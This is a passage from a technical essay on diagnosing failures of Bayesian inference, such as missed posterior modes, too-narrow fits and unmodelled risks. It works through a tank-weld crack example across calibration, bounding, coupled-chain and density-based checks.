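| Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.960 | 85.9% | 0.838 |
| Repulsion between predictions | 91.3% | 0.971 | 84.9% | 0.791 |

On CIFAR-10, repulsion between predictions reduced both accuracy and detection. It did raise the detection score for disagreement from 0.736 to 0.758, but the ordinary ensemble scored 0.843 using entropy.

Forced diversity can also create spread where there is no real uncertainty. Suppose earlier tests have determined the strain in the tank wall with a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and harm means a strain above 2. Two networks predict 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Training minimises their misfit minus a reward for being apart:

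a² / (2 × 0.1²) − c × ln a

The minimum is at a = 0.1√c. With c = 1, the networks predict 0.9 and 1.1, and their standard deviation matches the posterior's. With c = 400, they predict −1 and 3, so one of them predicts harm although the exact probability of harm is practically zero. An engineer who acts on the highest estimate would refuse a safe action because of the value someone chose for c.

The repulsion may also miss the uncertainty that matters. D'Angelo and Fortuin compare the networks' predictions on batches of training data, so the repulsion doesn't directly push the networks apart on an action unlike any in the data. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists other versions that act on the networks' internal features or on how their outputs respond to changes in the input. In every version, the user chooses which differences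 to encourage, and the networks can differ in those ways but still share an error in the harm probability.

### Calibration on simulated data

On simulated data, the user knows the true parameters and can test the inference without comparing runs. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the standard procedure (SBC). For each dataset simulated from a prior draw, the user runs the inference, keeps *M* roughly independent posterior draws of a chosen quantity, and counts how many are below its true value. Yao and colleagues' second check for variational fits is a version of SBC.

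If the inference is exact, the true value is distributed like one more draw from the posterior, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *M*. The user repeats the procedure on many datasets and checks whether the counts are uniform.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can catch errors that every restart repeats. The best factorised fit to the two correlated parameters had the correct means but a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. If the same error occurred on every simulated dataset, a parameter's true value would fall below the fit's 5% quantile about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

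The original version of SBC can pass a program that ignores the data. Suppose a program always gives the crack a probability of 0.5, whatever the scan shows. Half of the simulated tanks have cracks, so the program's draws have the same distribution as the true theories, and the program passes. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also comparing quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood.

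In the simulated tanks, 84% of sound welds give a clean scan and 64% of cracked welds do not, so the true theory has the higher likelihood 74% of the time. Exact posterior draws also match the theory with the higher likelihood 74% of the time, but draws from the program that ignores the scan match it only 50% of the time. With only two theories, many likelihoods are equal, so Modrák and colleagues break ties at random.

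Like Yao and colleagues' check, SBC tests only average performance over datasets simulated from the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* notes that repeating the inference so many times also takes a lot of computation. If the inference fails on one dataset in 1,000, a few hundred simulations will probably miss the failure, and even if they include it, a single odd count would not stand out.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of simulation-based calibration that tests the inference conditional on the user's data. This is closer to what an engineer needs for one decision. But if the inference has missed a mode and also supplies the parameters for the simulations, the simulated data will not represent that mode either.

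No version of SBC can detect that a model is wrong, because SBC simulates its data from that same model. Modrák and colleagues therefore recommend combining SBC with checks that compare the model's predictions with real data.

### Bounds from both directions

Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds *Z*, the total of prior × likelihood (0.60 for the tank), from below and above. Annealed importance sampling gives a nonnegative estimate of *Z* that is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality its logarithm is a probable lower bound on ln *Z*. Running the stages backwards, from the posterior to the prior, gives a probable upper bound, but the backward run must start with an exact draw from the posterior.

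If a user draws a theory at random from the prior and simulates data from it, that theory is an exact draw from the posterior given those data. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each simulated weld has a crack. Of the tanks with a clean scan, 70% then have sound welds, which matches the posterior probability.

Grosse and colleagues prove that the average gap between the two bounds is at least *J*, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the annealed draws and the posterior. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in a harm probability is at most √*J*/2. On their easiest test problem, with 1,000 stages, *J* was about 0.005, which limits the error to 0.036. But the average gap was about 0.07, so a user who knew the gap but not *J* could limit the error only to 0.13, which is too loose for an engineer with a harm limit of 0.05. On two harder problems with separated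 modes, the gap was only 9% and 26% larger than *J*.

Close agreement between the bounds on one dataset can still be misleading. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) treats the estimate of ln *Z* as correct for practical purposes once the bounds agree to within about 1 nat. Suppose the annealed runs for the tank almost always end at the sound weld. The forward estimate of *Z* is about 0.42. The backward estimate is also about 0.42 if the exact draw is the sound weld, which happens 70% of the time. Both estimates of ln *Z* are then only 0.36 nats too low, but the runs give a harm probability of 0.02 instead of 0.20. Across many simulated datasets with clean scans, about 30% of the backward runs would start at the crack and reveal a large gap.

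For real data there is no exact draw, so the bounds are no longer rigorous. Grosse and colleagues suggest estimating the model's broad settings, such as the noise level, from the real data, simulating similar data, and then checking that forward runs behave alike on both datasets. They describe this comparison as heuristic, and it would be misleading if the estimated settings were wrong.

### Coupled chains

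Coupled chains can bound the distance to the posterior on real data. Biswas and colleagues run two chains with the same rules and the same distribution of starting points, with one chain *L* steps ahead. The chains share random numbers in a way that lets them land on exactly the same state, after which they move together. Let *τ* be the step at which the leading chain meets the other. After *t* steps, the largest error in the probability of any event is at most the average, over many pairs, of

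max(0, (τ − L − t)/L rounded up)

The bound holds because the distance from step *t* to the posterior is at most the sum of the distances from step *t* to *t* + L, from *t* + L to *t* + 2L, and so on. Each of these distances is at most the probability that a pair has not yet met. Suppose L is 1,000, and 2% of pairs have not met after 5,000 steps but all meet within the next 1,000. The average is then 0.02, so the harm probability averaged over chains at step 5,000 is within 0.02 of the exact answer.

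The user has to estimate this average from a limited number of pairs, and rare long meeting times can dominate it. Biswas and colleagues tested chains on a target with equal modes at −4 and 4, and started them near 10. With L = 1, all 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer mode, so the estimated bound was misleadingly small. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, some chains jumped to the other mode before meeting, and the estimated bound was much larger.

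A lag of 18,000 steps solved the problem here, because it gave the leading chain time to reach the other mode. The three estimates, from 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, then agreed closely. But if the chains almost never cross between modes, as in Matsui Smola's experiment, no practical lag is long enough. The pairs would meet in the same mode, and the estimated bound would be close to zero even though the chains had missed half the posterior.

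### Using the target density

Dixit and Roy's method, which revealed that the four agreeing chains in the review by Roy had missed 88% of their target, uses the target density as well as the draws. It first estimates the density of a chain's draws. It then uses the ratio of prior times likelihood to that density to estimate the total *Z*, and compares the result with a total from numerical integration:

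missing share = |estimated total − integrated total| / integrated total

If the chains are stuck on the theory that the weld is sound, their draws give that theory probability 1, so the ratio is 0.42/1 = 0.42. The integrated total is 0.60, so the missing share is (0.60 − 0.42)/0.60 = 0.30, which equals the posterior probability of the crack and exceeds the recommended limit of 0.05.

With many parameters, numerical integration is impossible and estimates of the draws' density become unreliable. Annealed importance sampling could estimate the total instead. An estimate far above 0.42 would be evidence that the chains had missed part of the posterior, but one near 0.42 would prove little, since the annealed runs might have missed the same mode. Even a missing share within the limit can matter. If the chains miss 4% of the posterior and harm is certain there, they underestimate the probability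 of harm by up to 0.04.

Other checks, such as Pareto k-hat, use the density only where the draws are. Roy also mentions a measure by Gorham and Mackey that uses only the slope of the log density, so it does not need *Z*. Grosse and colleagues object that its strong guarantee does not cover posteriors with several modes. The slope near one mode is almost the same whether a distant mode holds 1% of the posterior or 99%.

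### A bound with an assumption about unmeasured error

Matsui Smola proved that no finite list of checks can certify convergence, but also gives a bound for users who can limit the error that the checks don't measure. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the chain's average and the posterior's over a set of smooth functions of limited size. If *M* limits the part of this distance that the checks measure, including random error, and *U* limits the rest, then

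distance ≤ √(M² + U²)

With M = 0.03 and U = 0.04, the distance is at most 0.05. If both limits hold at every inspection with 95% probability, the user can stop as soon as the bound is small enough without weakening the guarantee. The bound applies directly only to the chosen smooth functions, so a harm probability that jumps at a threshold needs separate treatment.

One way to get *U* is to assume a limit *R* on how far the starting distribution is from the posterior. If the chains start with exact draws from a region that holds a share *w* of the posterior, the smallest valid *R* is √(1/*w* − 1), and *U* grows in proportion to *R*. For chains that start at the sound weld, *w* is 0.7 and *R* is 0.65. If the sound weld had 1% of the posterior, *R* would be 9.9. Chains that never leave the sound weld would produce the same draws and pass the same comparisons between runs in both cases, so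 the user needs separate evidence about how much of the posterior lies elsewhere to justify the smaller *R*.

In 16 tests, Matsui Smola assumed R = 0.8 when the correct value was larger or infinite. The resulting bounds fell below the actual distance on three of the four types of target. In one of these cases the correct value was 2.819, and with it the bound held in all 100 repetitions for each of two samplers.

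Even with a valid *R*, the bound is hard to use. Measuring *M* requires independent posterior draws or another reference with a known error, which most users don't have. The bound held in all 500 repetitions on each of five regression problems, but every repetition used 16,384 chains and 65,536 exact posterior draws. When the user also had to estimate how the errors could vary, the final bound was about 0.37, compared with 0.06 for a simpler bound that measures the whole distance directly and needs no *R*. In another set of tests, the allowance for random error with only four chains was 2.44, which is larger than the maximum possible distance.

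### Checking one harm estimate

Suppose each of the engineer's four runs gives a harm probability of 0.02 or 0.03 for the tank. She could make the following checks, in order, before relying on these estimates.

| Step | What it would catch | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Run SBC on simulated tanks, using both the harm probability and the likelihood | Coding errors, ignored data, and fits that are usually too narrow | Failures on rare datasets |
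| Simulate cracked welds with clean scans, and check that the runs give the crack a probability of 0.3 | A sampler that cannot find this danger | Dangers she did not simulate |
| Repeat the inference on the real scan with starts from the prior, tempering and a second algorithm | Errors from one starting region or one sampler | Modes that every method misses |
| Compute prior × likelihood directly for every dangerous theory she knows | Known theories to which the runs gave too little weight | Theories she has not thought of |
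| Estimate the remaining error with coupled chains, and lower the harm limit by that amount | Slow convergence | Modes that the chains almost never reach |
| Compare the model's predictions with real observations | Models that fit the data badly | Wrong models that fit the data well |

The fourth step is enough to reject the four reports. The product of prior and likelihood is 0.18 for the crack and 0.42 for the sound weld, so the crack's probability cannot be negligible. With continuous parameters, she would have to estimate the total of this product over the whole mode, because a high but narrow peak can hold little probability.

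These steps may not reveal a danger that the model leaves out. Suppose one old tank in ten also has a corroded support, which the scan cannot show and which always fails at the higher pressure. Exact inference with the engineer's two theories gives a harm probability of 0.20, but the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. Corrected runs would still pass every step, and if no tank has yet run at the higher pressure, past observations would not contradict the model either.
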